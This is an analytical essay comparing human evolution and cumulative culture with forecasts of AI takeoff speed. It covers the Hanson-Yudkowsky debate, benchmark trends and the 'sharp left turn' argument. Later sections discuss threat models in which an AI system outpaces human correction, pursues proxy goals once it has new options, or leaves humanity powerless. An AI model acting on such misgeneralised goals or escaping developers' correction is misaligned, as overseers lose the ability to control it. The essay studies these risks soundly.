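Archaeology records what groups did, so it doesn't show how much cleverer an individual human is than an individual ape. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared two explanations of human ability. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should outperform apes on every kind of task. If humans are specialised for learning from others, young children should outperform apes on social tasks but perform similarly on physical ones.

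The team gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre, in close contact with people. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two quantities was larger, and pulling in a reward with a stick. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, finding food by following a hint, and working out what a person was trying to do. These are the percentages of correct responses.

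| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' aims and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The largest gap was in learning from a demonstration. When an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside, the apes tried to bite or break it, while the children copied the experimenter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*.

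The tie on physical tasks depends on the stick task, which each participant tried only once. In that task, 74 per cent of chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23 per cent of children. Without it, the children lead on physical tasks by about 73 per cent to 68. On the other three tasks about causes and tools, they lead by about 80 per cent to 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and accept that the distinctive human ability could be a broader grasp of hidden causes, including other people's intentions.

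The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, and many were close to adulthood, while the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them. An adult human without culture might therefore reason better than an adult chimpanzee, even though the children and chimpanzees scored equally. Testing this directly would require raising a child without culture, which would be unethical.

Critics have also questioned the social results. The primatologist Frans de Waal pointed out that the experimenters were human, so only the children were tested by members of their own species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that this made no apparent difference in earlier studies with the same social tasks. Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, object that the comparison did not control for how the participants were raised, which could greatly affect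 tests of communication.

In a later comparison, *The lemur baseline*, seven species of apes, monkeys and lemurs differed on the physical tasks but not on the social ones. One interpretation is that social skills barely changed across the primates until humans appeared. Another is that the social tasks were too hard, or too tailored to humans, to show differences among other primates. It would be surprising if mouse lemurs, which weigh less than 100 grams, really matched chimpanzees in social understanding.

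The experiment gives good evidence that small children are furthest ahead of apes in learning from others, but weaker evidence that humans and apes are otherwise equal. Ability and culture are also hard to separate, because a brain that copies well is useful only where there is something worth copying, and becomes more useful as the culture grows richer. Püschel and colleagues note that the accelerating growth of the brain fits this sort of feedback.

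### How gradual change can cross a threshold

If brains grew slowly and toolmaking stayed simple for over two million years, something has to explain why knowledge later took off. The following equations are an illustration with invented numbers, not a model that anyone has fitted to the human past. Let C(t) be the number of techniques that a population has in generation t. The next generation successfully copies a share f of them and invents i new ones, so

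C(t+1) = f·C(t) + i

The stock stops growing when each generation forgets as many techniques as it invents, which happens at

C = i/(1 − f)

If a population invents one technique per generation and copies 90 per cent of its existing techniques, it levels off at 10 techniques, but if it copies 99 per cent, it levels off at 100. Slightly better copying therefore produces ten times as much knowledge without people becoming any more inventive.

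New techniques often come from old ones, as when someone fixes a stone point to a stick to make a spear. To include this, suppose that each generation also adds g new techniques for every one it inherits:

C(t+1) = (f + g)·C(t) + i

If f + g is less than 1, the stock settles at i/(1 − f − g). If f + g is greater than 1, the stock grows without limit and at an increasing rate, because additions exceed losses however much people already know. The table shows the final stock when people make one free-standing invention per generation.

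| Share copied, f | Final stock if g = 0 | Final stock if g = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 0.92 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| 0.94 | 16.7 | 25 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.98 | 50 | No limit |
| 0.99 | 100 | No limit |

In the last column, the first increase of 0.02 in copying adds about four techniques, while the increase from 0.96 to 0.98 removes the ceiling. An observer who saw only the techniques might suspect a sudden change in the brain, even though copying had improved steadily.

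Growth is still slow at first after a population crosses the threshold. Suppose a population with g = 0.02 has settled at 100 techniques, which corresponds to f = 0.97, and f then rises to 0.99. The next generation has 102 techniques, a gain few people would notice. Reaching 1,000 takes about 170 generations, or roughly 4,300 years. If f rises only to 0.981, just beyond the threshold, reaching 1,000 takes about 15,000 years.

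Real populations would depart from these equations. Easy inventions might run out, which would lower g, and a larger body of knowledge might be harder to teach, which would lower f. Either effect could bring back a ceiling. The feedback between population and technology, which Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger also describe in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (2009), could have the opposite effect.

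Published models support the emphasis on copying. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, formally tested the common idea that culture accumulates only if people copy accurately. They found that accuracy mattered most, combining existing traits mattered less, and inventing entirely new ones hardly mattered. In the illustration, combination corresponds roughly to g and new invention to i.

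*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes simulations in which brains and reliance on social learning evolve together. If everyone starts out learning from others, large brains and social learning evolve under a wide range of conditions once copying is more than 85 per cent accurate. If individuals start out learning alone, copying has to be nearly perfect. This is because the early stages of dependence on copying can reduce an individual's chances of surviving and reproducing, and a species has to get through them before it benefits from culture. That would help explain why cumulative culture is so rare. The simulations were deliberately designed to make conditions hard for social learning, so the true thresholds may be lower.

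Small-scale laboratory experiments also support this. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews studies in which chains of volunteers made paper aeroplanes, baskets or hand-axes, each learning from those before. Improvements were more likely to build up when people could teach or talk, and when groups were larger or partly connected. The products could improve even if nobody understood why a change worked, as long as people copied the successful versions, so a culture can have solutions that no member is clever enough to have designed.

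### Losing skills in Tasmania

A population that crosses a threshold can also fall back below it. According to Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Tasmanians lost a series of valuable skills over about 8,000 years. The losses probably included bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears and nets. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, leaving its people with a much smaller group to learn from.

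In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight. The average change in skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β·(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of people who learn from each other, α measures how far a typical copy falls short, and β measures how much copies vary. A larger group has more chances of producing someone who surpasses the person being copied. *Model 9*, a tutorial on Henrich's work, uses fishhooks as an example. Some people forget how to make them or fail to pass the skill on, but in a large group others carry on the tradition.

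If α is 7 times β, a skill survives in groups of more than about 620 people. For a slightly harder skill, with α at 8 times β, the minimum is about 1,670. A population that shrank from 2,000 to 1,000 would keep the first skill and gradually lose the second, even if every individual stayed as intelligent as before.

Critics of the model argue that it links population size to culture only under restrictive assumptions. If children learn mainly from their parents, for example, they benefit little from a distant master fishhook-maker. Among recent hunter-gatherers, larger populations do not have larger toolkits, which is also a problem for Henrich's model. The anthropologist Dwight Read (2006) argued that the Tasmanians' technology was not a failure, because simpler tools were adequate for the way they lived. Tasmania is therefore doubtful evidence that population size affects culture. It is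 much less controversial that people can lose complex skills without becoming less intelligent.

### Elephants, ravens and moths

Elephants and moths hardly compete, so greater ability would give elephants no reason or opportunity to displace moths. This partly answers the objection that elephants do not dominate moths despite being far more intelligent. But the same objection can be made with other species. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens match great apes on tests like those of Herrmann and colleagues. Neither ravens nor great apes control the fate of the animals around them.

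Neuron counts do not remove the problem. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. That leaves only about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, while humans have about 16 billion in the cortex alone. Cortical neurons could therefore explain the difference between humans and elephants, but they are a less convincing explanation for the difference between humans and whales. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human figure. Pilot whales have no hands and cannot make fire, which may matter more than any difference in neurons.

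A better reply is that if power over other species comes from accumulated knowledge, differences in intelligence below some threshold should have little effect on dominance, just as the first few improvements in copying barely change the stock of techniques. Elephants and ravens would then both be below that threshold. The objection defeats the idea that dominance rises in step with intelligence, but humans may still have crossed a threshold that no other living animal has crossed.

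On this reply, human dominance came from accurate copying, large connected populations and a long time to accumulate knowledge. This changes the second species argument, because a single brilliant newcomer would not automatically have the same advantage. One threshold in human evolution would not show that there is another above the human level. However, AI systems can learn from what people have already written down, so they need not repeat the slow early accumulation.

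Human dominance also came long after the apparent beginning of cumulative culture. If Paige and Perreault have the date right, hominins had been building on inherited techniques for more than 500,000 years before many large animals died out in Australia and the Americas. For most of that time hominins lived in a few scattered populations, and several of their species went extinct.

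## Using human evolution to predict the speed of AI progress

Human brains grew gradually, yet human power over other animals became overwhelming. Some forecasters expect AI to make a similar leap once it reaches a certain level. Others think humans rose abruptly only because natural selection had long favoured traits other than technological ability, and that AI developers have no reason to do the same.

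The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over the question in blog posts in 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself extremely quickly.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In the post *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have watched the universe up to the arrival of humans but have never seen an intelligent being. The sceptic points out that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without building anything complicated. The believer predicts that in a billion years, brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade. Both greatly underestimate what humans will do. The sceptic has extrapolated sensibly from everything that has happened so far, and the story is meant to show that such extrapolation can fail badly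 when a new way of designing things appears.

The story doesn't show that AI would be another such novelty. For that Yudkowsky relies on a longer argument, which he set out in the post *Hard Takeoff* and developed in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). In outline it runs:

1. Over the last few million years, natural selection enlarged the hominid brain three- to fivefold and adjusted its wiring, but kept the basic layout of an ape's brain.
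2. This modest change gave humans enormously more power than chimpanzees have.
3. The later improvements did not take evolution much longer than the earlier ones, so the returns to improving brains did not diminish.
4. Nothing known about minds suggests that improvement becomes much harder just above the human level.
5. Natural selection worked in the same way however clever its products became, but AI systems that could do AI research would speed up their own improvement.
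6. Once AI systems reach that point, progress will therefore either stall or become extremely fast, and a steady middle course is unlikely.

Human evolution is evidence only for the claims about brains. The claim about AI systems improving themselves has to stand on other grounds.

Fossils don't record how hard an improvement was to find, so Yudkowsky turns to genetics. Suppose a new mutation raises its bearers' average number of offspring by a fraction s. It has only about a 2s chance of ever spreading to the whole population, and if it does spread, it takes about

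2·ln(N)/s

generations, where N is the size of the population. With an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the spread takes 875 generations. If later improvements to the brain had brought only a hundredth of that benefit, each would have had a 0.06 per cent chance of spreading and would have needed 87,500 generations, or about 2.2 million years. Evolution would almost have stopped. Since brains kept changing, the benefit of each mutation cannot have fallen very far.

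He makes a similar argument from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. A mutation might let the brain do the same work on 19 per cent. If extra thinking were of little use, hominids would have saved the energy and evolved smaller brains. Their brains grew instead, so additional thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

Both arguments measure the benefit in offspring, which is a weakness. Someone slightly cleverer than their rivals might have many more children, so large reproductive benefits could have come from small gains in ability. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen when people choose clever mates. He also thinks selection very likely concentrated more on brains as hominids came to depend on them. If so, a million years late in hominid evolution represents more selection for intelligence than a million years early on.

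The second step is harder to defend, because it credits brains with power that also depended on culture. Brains grew for over two million years while stone tools hardly changed, and much of what separates people from chimpanzees accumulated only afterwards. Yudkowsky is fairly cautious in *Hard Takeoff*, saying the gap between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a critical threshold. Several million years left time for a cascade of changes, each making the next more likely. He also cites a sudden increase in the sophistication of artefacts a few tens of thousands of years ago, but African finds have made it doubtful that the increase was sudden.

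Yudkowsky's report makes one fairly definite prediction about timing. Evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans, so Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers needed eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach the human level. But AI development has not followed these stages. AI systems could write essays and computer programs before anyone had built a robot that could forage like an ape, so it is hard to say when we should have started counting.

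### What natural selection favoured

Paul Christiano accepts that humans rose abruptly but argues that we shouldn't expect the same of AI. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument that evolution did not mainly select chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. The abilities that later made humans powerful only partly overlapped with those that helped chimpanzees survive, so there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture but that natural selection was unlikely to find.

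Selection pressures also change as a species changes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5 per cent of the selection acting on a species' brain favours skills that support culture, and that this rises to 100 per cent once culture becomes useful. Those skills then improve 20 times as fast, which would look like a sudden take-off to anyone who looked only at culture, even though the total amount of selection is the same.

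AI developers select for usefulness from the start. If a small change made a program much better at research, someone would probably make that change as soon as they could, because even a mediocre research assistant is worth money. Christiano therefore expects people to build and use weaker versions of any powerful system before the powerful one arrives. Progress could still be very fast, but it would not jump from a barely useful system to one that can outdo humanity.

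Christiano argues that culture can be very good for a species in the long run and still do little for the first animal that is slightly better at it. This is his answer to the objection that natural selection always favours reproductive success, and that humans are extremely successful. Selection does not favour a trait because it will help a creature's distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group.

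### Would developers notice sooner?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo replies that Christiano's argument depends on two claims. The first is that some simple changes would have made apes far better at culture, which Ngo gives about a 50 per cent chance. The second is that people are good at finding the equivalent changes to AI. Ngo gives only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

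If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 per cent. This supports Yudkowsky less strongly than it seems to, because the first claim could be false in ways that don't help him. If chimpanzees needed a long series of complicated changes to become cultural animals, AI developers may need a long series too, and there would be no reason to expect a leap. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thought the arguments were speculative and that many other things could affect the speed.

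Apes may have little culture because culture is hardly useful until they can copy one another accurately. Ngo gave this a 40 per cent chance of being the main explanation. If so, the usefulness of culture rises abruptly as copying improves, and something similar might happen with AI. But skills that are easy to copy, such as cracking a nut, would become worth copying long before hard ones, such as building a boat, so the total amount of culture might still rise smoothly.

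Ngo thought it slightly more likely, at 45 per cent, that natural selection did not favour changes that would have been useful. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, so the first animal with a talent for it gains nothing, and listeners risk being deceived. This explanation suits Christiano's argument. But many animals help their relatives even when this harms them, and a mother could teach her young even if the rest of the species lacked the skill. Ngo still found it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. He assigned the remaining 15 per cent to the possibility that cultural skills are complicated and depend on other abilities that have to evolve first.

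Developers have overlooked good ideas before. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the networks' limitations. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee. An oversight matters more if computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Suppose an idea works at any scale, but nobody tries it until computers are 100 times as powerful. The field then skips the weaker systems it would have built along the way, and the first system to use the idea is already strong.

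Developers also leave most of the detailed design to the training process, and they cannot always specify what they want from it. They may train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that broader abilities follow. Ngo gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict text but that turned out to be able to do many other things. This seems similar to the chimpanzee's situation, since training for one skill produced others as by-products.

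Still, such by-products go unnoticed for much less time in AI development than in evolution. People began testing GPT-3 on many tasks as soon as they could use it, and developers then trained later models on the tasks that customers cared about. Natural selection may have taken hundreds of thousands of generations to make the same adjustment. Christiano's argument holds despite a delay of a year or two if AI improves only moderately in that time. It would be weaker if AI could go from weak to very strong within a year.

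### Steps that happen only once

Christiano and Ngo both assume that something like the human leap could happen again. Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that much of it could not. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one they can use to describe the history of life and the motion of planets, and from having no cumulative technology to building on their ancestors' inventions. Vinding describes these as steps from zero to one. Later science can make predictions more accurate, but it cannot repeat the change from having no theories to having some.

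Vinding adds that these steps came mainly from interaction between brains. Early humans probably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as people today, but there was no mathematics to teach them. So a better "brain" alone would not give a machine a comparable advantage, and he thinks the comparison with chimpanzees makes people overestimate the chance that one AI system will suddenly pull ahead.

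Yudkowsky had considered an argument like this, and part of his discussion supports Vinding. Most of the benefit of sharing knowledge could come from being able to share any of it. A thousand beings who can share 1 per cent of what they learn might outperform a hundred million who share nothing, but even a thousand who share everything might lose to a hundred million who share 1 per cent. Yudkowsky replies that every gain is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that this has never stopped new gains from arriving. He finds it hard to believe that a species as young as ours has already crossed all the important thresholds.

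Vinding's own examples support this reply. He counts books and hard disks among the results of the human leap, but people talked for a very long time before anyone wrote. Writing was therefore another step from zero to one, taken by people who already had language. No one can take that step again, but this doesn't settle whether a further one remains, such as passing a complete skill directly from one mind to another.

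We also learn little about the size of a change by calling it a step from zero to one. The first chipped stone was such a step, while the change from a horse-drawn cart to a jet aircraft only improved existing transport. But improvements of that kind did far more to increase what people could do to other species or to each other.

Vinding also claims that humans could understand a more capable mind in a way that chimpanzees cannot understand humans. He quotes Hanson, who says goldfish fail to understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have abstract theories, and physics, economics and game theory set limits on what any mind could do. Vinding also quotes Ramez Naam, who points out that we can already calculate how much computing a machine built around a star could perform.

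This seems right as far as it goes, and it is a real difference from the chimpanzee's position. But to understand what kind of thing an opponent is doesn't mean being able to predict or resist it. Chess, which Vinding uses for another purpose, is a good example. Players have ratings on the Elo scale, and the formula

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

gives the average result for a player rated D points below the opponent, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. Vinding puts the highest human rating ever at 2,882, that of Magnus Carlsen, and the best possible machine at around 3,600. Beginners start at about 300. He concludes that the human range is wide and that little room remains above it. But a gap of 718 points gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.016, or three draws and no wins in every hundred games. He would understand the rules, the machine's aim and probably many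 of its moves, and would lose nearly every time.

Chess also has a ceiling, perfect play, and nobody knows of a similar ceiling in science or war. Vinding acknowledges that chess is only one example. Chess is better evidence for his view that progress through the human range can be slow. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997, while their computing power grew about a millionfold.

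### How innovations spread

Hanson's objection concerns who would benefit from a leap, which affects how far ahead one AI system could get. In the 2008 debate he pointed out that chimpanzees could not copy the innovations in hominid brains, because useful genes rarely cross between species. Those innovations could spread only as humans did. Within human societies, innovations also spread by imitation and communication, so the first to have one gains a smaller advantage. He thought the gains from farming and industry had been much less unequal than those from the origin of life, when one form apparently eliminated all its rivals.

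Hanson also looked for a group that had tried to pull ahead by improving its own tools. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at designing computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start in so important a technology, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

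Yudkowsky answered that a computer mouse is nothing like a larger prefrontal cortex, because it leaves the user's brain unchanged. Even if AI systems shared improvements with each other, people could not install them in their own heads. He also expected AI systems to differ so much in design that sharing what they had learned would be hard. That expectation has not held up very well, since rival companies now mostly build on the same published design, the transformer. But his point about human brains still stands, so innovations could spread freely among AI systems and leave people in the chimpanzees' position.

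The earlier transitions were also less widely shared than Hanson's comparison suggests. Farming began in a few places, and Britain, where industry first took off, had only about 1 per cent of the world's people in 1800. Hanson himself writes that farmers displaced hunters. Many hunters' descendants eventually farmed, but other hunters lost their land to people who had started farming earlier.

How far the first group gets ahead depends on how long the others take to copy it and on how fast everything is growing. If growth doubles output every D years and rivals are L years behind, the leader's advantage is

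2^(L/D)

In an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year, rivals who are five years behind produce about 14 per cent less than the leader. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson expected AI to bring doubling times of between a month and a year. If output doubled every year, a six-month lead would put the leader about 41 per cent ahead. If it doubled every month, the same lead would give the leader 64 times its rivals' output. To keep the outcome as balanced as it was in the industrial revolution, the information that Hanson expects to leak to rivals would therefore have to leak much faster than it did then.

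### Only successful planets have observers

All these arguments treat the evolution of human intelligence as typical. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) explains why this might be misleading. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, every civilisation that considers the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Our existence is therefore little evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily or only by extreme luck.

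Several writers have argued that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. This argument is much weaker if evolution needed extraordinary luck. There may also be no smooth path from simple brains to clever ones.

The dates of the main events in evolution still give some information despite this problem. Yudkowsky, building on work by Hanson, explains why with an example about burglars picking locks. Suppose one lock takes up to 200 hours to open and another up to 20, with every time equally likely, and consider only the rare burglars who open both within two hours. The harder lock has a 1 in 2,000 chance of opening in any particular six-minute interval, and the easier lock has a 1 in 200 chance. The chance that the harder lock took about an hour and a half and the easier one about half an hour is therefore 1 in 400,000. The chance of the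 reverse is the same, so among successful burglars the harder lock took no longer on average than the easier one.

If human ancestors had to pass several very unlikely steps, those steps should be scattered across the whole history of life, however unlikely each one was. If there were five such steps in four billion years, the chance that a particular one took six million years or less would be under 1 per cent. The period from ape-like ancestors to modern humans is therefore probably too short to contain one. Because of the selection effect, we can't tell how hard it was to evolve animals like apes, but evolving modern humans from them was probably about as easy as it looks.

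This supports Yudkowsky's view more than his critics', although it doesn't establish a sudden rise, since an easy path could also be smooth. Shulman and Bostrom also find that the conclusion depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. One popular approach gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist, so it favours easy evolution almost regardless of the fossil evidence. On other approaches, they think the evidence is still compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, but rules out many specific versions of that idea.

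Evolution's timetable is no better as a guide to how long engineers will need. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that repeating a billion years of nervous-system evolution on a computer within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16. But much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune systems, and it often worked against intelligence because large brains use energy and slow down growth. Deliberately selecting for intelligence could therefore reduce the computation needed, perhaps by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for choosing between these figures.

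### The AI record

In 2008 Yudkowsky named some outcomes that would count against his view. In one, programmers with only partial insight push an AI system fairly smoothly up to average human ability, doing most of the improving themselves. He thought this was possible but unlikely, and he did not think such a system could continue smoothly past the level of a very clever human without setting off an intelligence explosion. Christiano, by contrast, argues that AI ability will rise fairly smoothly, with useful systems at every level.

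Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (both 2026), and the ARC Prize Foundation's 2026 reports on the puzzles.

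| Measure | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Best in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 | 150 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| METR time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Not yet released | Not yet released | 0.5% in March, 30% in July, 63% in September |

Epoch's index has sped up, but without any great leap. Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 8. By September 2026 the extra 7 points a year had put AI roughly two years ahead of where the old pace would have taken it, but that lead built up gradually over almost two and a half years. The speed-up could be a mild version of Ngo's overlooked idea, because developers began training models to reason at length before answering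 at around the time it began. If so, the discovery made progress faster without causing a sudden jump.

METR's time horizons look explosive on an ordinary graph but quite regular on a logarithmic one. METR's January 2026 table shows the horizon doubling about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent but hardly changed the overall pattern. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so these figures cannot show whether progress jumped in 2026.

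The ARC-AGI-3 scores do look abrupt, which may be partly due to the kind of measure used. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake causes failure, a system that repeatedly halves its error rate can score near zero for a while and then improve sharply.

| Errors per step | Steps it can complete half the time | Success on the 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 5% | 14 | 0.6% |
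| 2.5% | 27 | 8% |
| 1.25% | 55 | 28% |
| 0.63% | 111 | 53% |
| 0.31% | 221 | 73% |

The middle column doubles each time, as METR's horizon does. In the last column, the same system seems useless for a while and then seems to learn the task suddenly. Test designers also tend to choose problems that current systems cannot solve, so scores usually start near zero.

This probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If we treat the ARC-AGI-3 score as the chance of getting through such a chain, a rise from 0.5 to 63 per cent means the error rate fell about elevenfold, whatever the chain's length. METR's recent trend would give about a fourfold improvement in six months. The comparison is rough, because a single mistake in a puzzle doesn't necessarily end the attempt, but it suggests that AI improved faster on the puzzles than on METR's tasks. Developers may also have worked on this sort of problem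 once the test was public. There are no scores from before March 2026, so we can't tell how many years of earlier progress the rise represents.

The software around a model can affect its score as much as several months of progress. GPT-6 Astra's 63 per cent comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's standard set-up for comparing models. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 per cent in a set-up with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Comparing the March score with that figure would show an even larger leap, but the two scores come from different set-ups.

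So far, broad measures of AI progress fit Christiano's view better than they fit a single leap from useless to overwhelming. They also fit the outcome that Yudkowsky thought unlikely, in which researchers improve AI fairly smoothly. But people directed most AI research during these years, so the record has hardly tested his claim about what happens when AI systems do the research themselves.

A measure that rises smoothly can also fail to show the most important change. A plot of hominid brain volume would show no jump when humans became able to wipe out the largest animals on a continent.

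## Whether AI training will repeat the break between evolution and culture

A modern engineer differs from a toolmaker of 100,000 years ago mostly through learning, which didn't have to pass through the genes. Natural selection had built a learner, which then gained abilities far faster than selection could add them. AI training might repeat this pattern. Gradient descent would slowly build a system that can learn for itself, and the system would then gain abilities faster through its own learning than through training. Natural selection and training are the outer processes, which build a learner, and the inner process is the learning that the resulting brain or program does.

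### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, named this kind of break in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects some team's AI to eventually start performing well far outside the situations its training covered. It could then master physics, bioengineering and psychology without practising its most impressive feats, much as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

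Soares was more concerned with what would happen to the system's aims. Natural selection favoured apes that left many descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire, not a wish to maximise their descendants. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they did not adopt it as their overriding goal, and they invented contraception. Soares expects training to give AI systems similar rough substitutes for what developers want, which would work while a system was weak and fail once it had new options. Alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend) would then break down just as the system became dangerous.

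His reason is that feedback from the world corrects false beliefs and bad plans whatever goal a system has, so many kinds of training push the system towards competence, but nothing comparable pushes it towards one particular goal. He also says he does not mean self-improvement, because humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

Soares explains the argument about learning speed more clearly in a follow-up post, where he answers an imagined version of the researcher Vivek Hebbar. This imagined Hebbar thinks each training step makes a system slightly more capable and slightly better behaved. Soares expects many of the gains in capability to come from outside training, just as many human abilities are in textbooks and not in genomes. Developers might then be unable to correct the system quickly through training, because its new abilities would not have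 come from training.

### Learning that dies with the animal

The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that humans made such a turn but argues that AI development lacks its cause. In most species, he says, what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Selection slightly changes the mix of genes, and the next generation has to learn everything again.

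Culture allowed some human learning to survive. Pope supposes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. While natural selection takes one step, a single brain then makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

updates. Even if only one part in 10,000 of a generation's learning enters the culture, culture advances more than 100,000 times as fast as the genes. On this account, the jump did not require a sudden improvement in the brain. An enormous amount of learning had always been going on, and humans stopped losing all of it.

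AI training loses much less, because each update changes the weights that hold the system's knowledge and the next update starts from the result. The training text is a product of human culture, so the system can absorb in months what people took thousands of generations to accumulate. Developers train trial versions to choose a design, but these are small. Pope cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which engineers predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. A hundred trial runs at a thousandth of the full size would use a tenth as much computation as the final run.

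Developers usually train each new leading model from scratch, which looks more like the death of a generation. Pope replies that each model uses several times as much computation as the last, so little would be gained by saving the earlier work. If each run uses r times as much as the one before, all the earlier runs together amount to at most

1/r + 1/r² + 1/r³ + … = 1/(r − 1)

of the newest run. That is a ninth if r is 10 and a half if r is 3. Human generations, by contrast, each do about the same amount of learning per person, so the results of a thousand generations could in principle add up to a thousand times what one generation learns. Pope's reply therefore depends on continued growth in training runs. If they stopped growing, the discarded work would pile up, as it does with animals.

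His estimate for humans treats all brain updates as equally useful, although children spend many of them learning to see, walk and talk, as their parents did. This matters less than it might seem, because by his arithmetic culture would keep pace with the genes even if it retained only one part in 1.26 billion of what brains learn.

Pope explains why culture could be so much faster than genes, but not what started its rapid growth after such a long delay. Many animals imitate their parents, so some of what they learn outlives them. If early toolmakers also copied each other, some of their knowledge survived too, yet stone tools barely grew more complex until about 600,000 years ago. Saving some knowledge was evidently not enough. This fits the earlier threshold model, in which a culture stops growing unless people copy accurately enough.

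### What corresponds to evolution

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies the brain, had already questioned the comparison between evolution and a training run. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021), he compares the human genome to the code that engineers write for a learning program. A person's lifetime of learning corresponds to the training run, and the adult to the trained system. Evolution corresponds to the engineers' search for good learning algorithms.

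Byrnes observes that people invented and programmed all the well-known learning algorithms. Similarly, engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding thousands of machines and keeping the best flyers. An evolutionary search for a learner would also be very slow, because each candidate has to learn before anyone can judge it. If learning takes a month, the search can complete only 120 successive steps in ten years. Automated search is more useful for adjusting a few settings in a design that people already understand.

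The forecast changes with the choice of counterparts.

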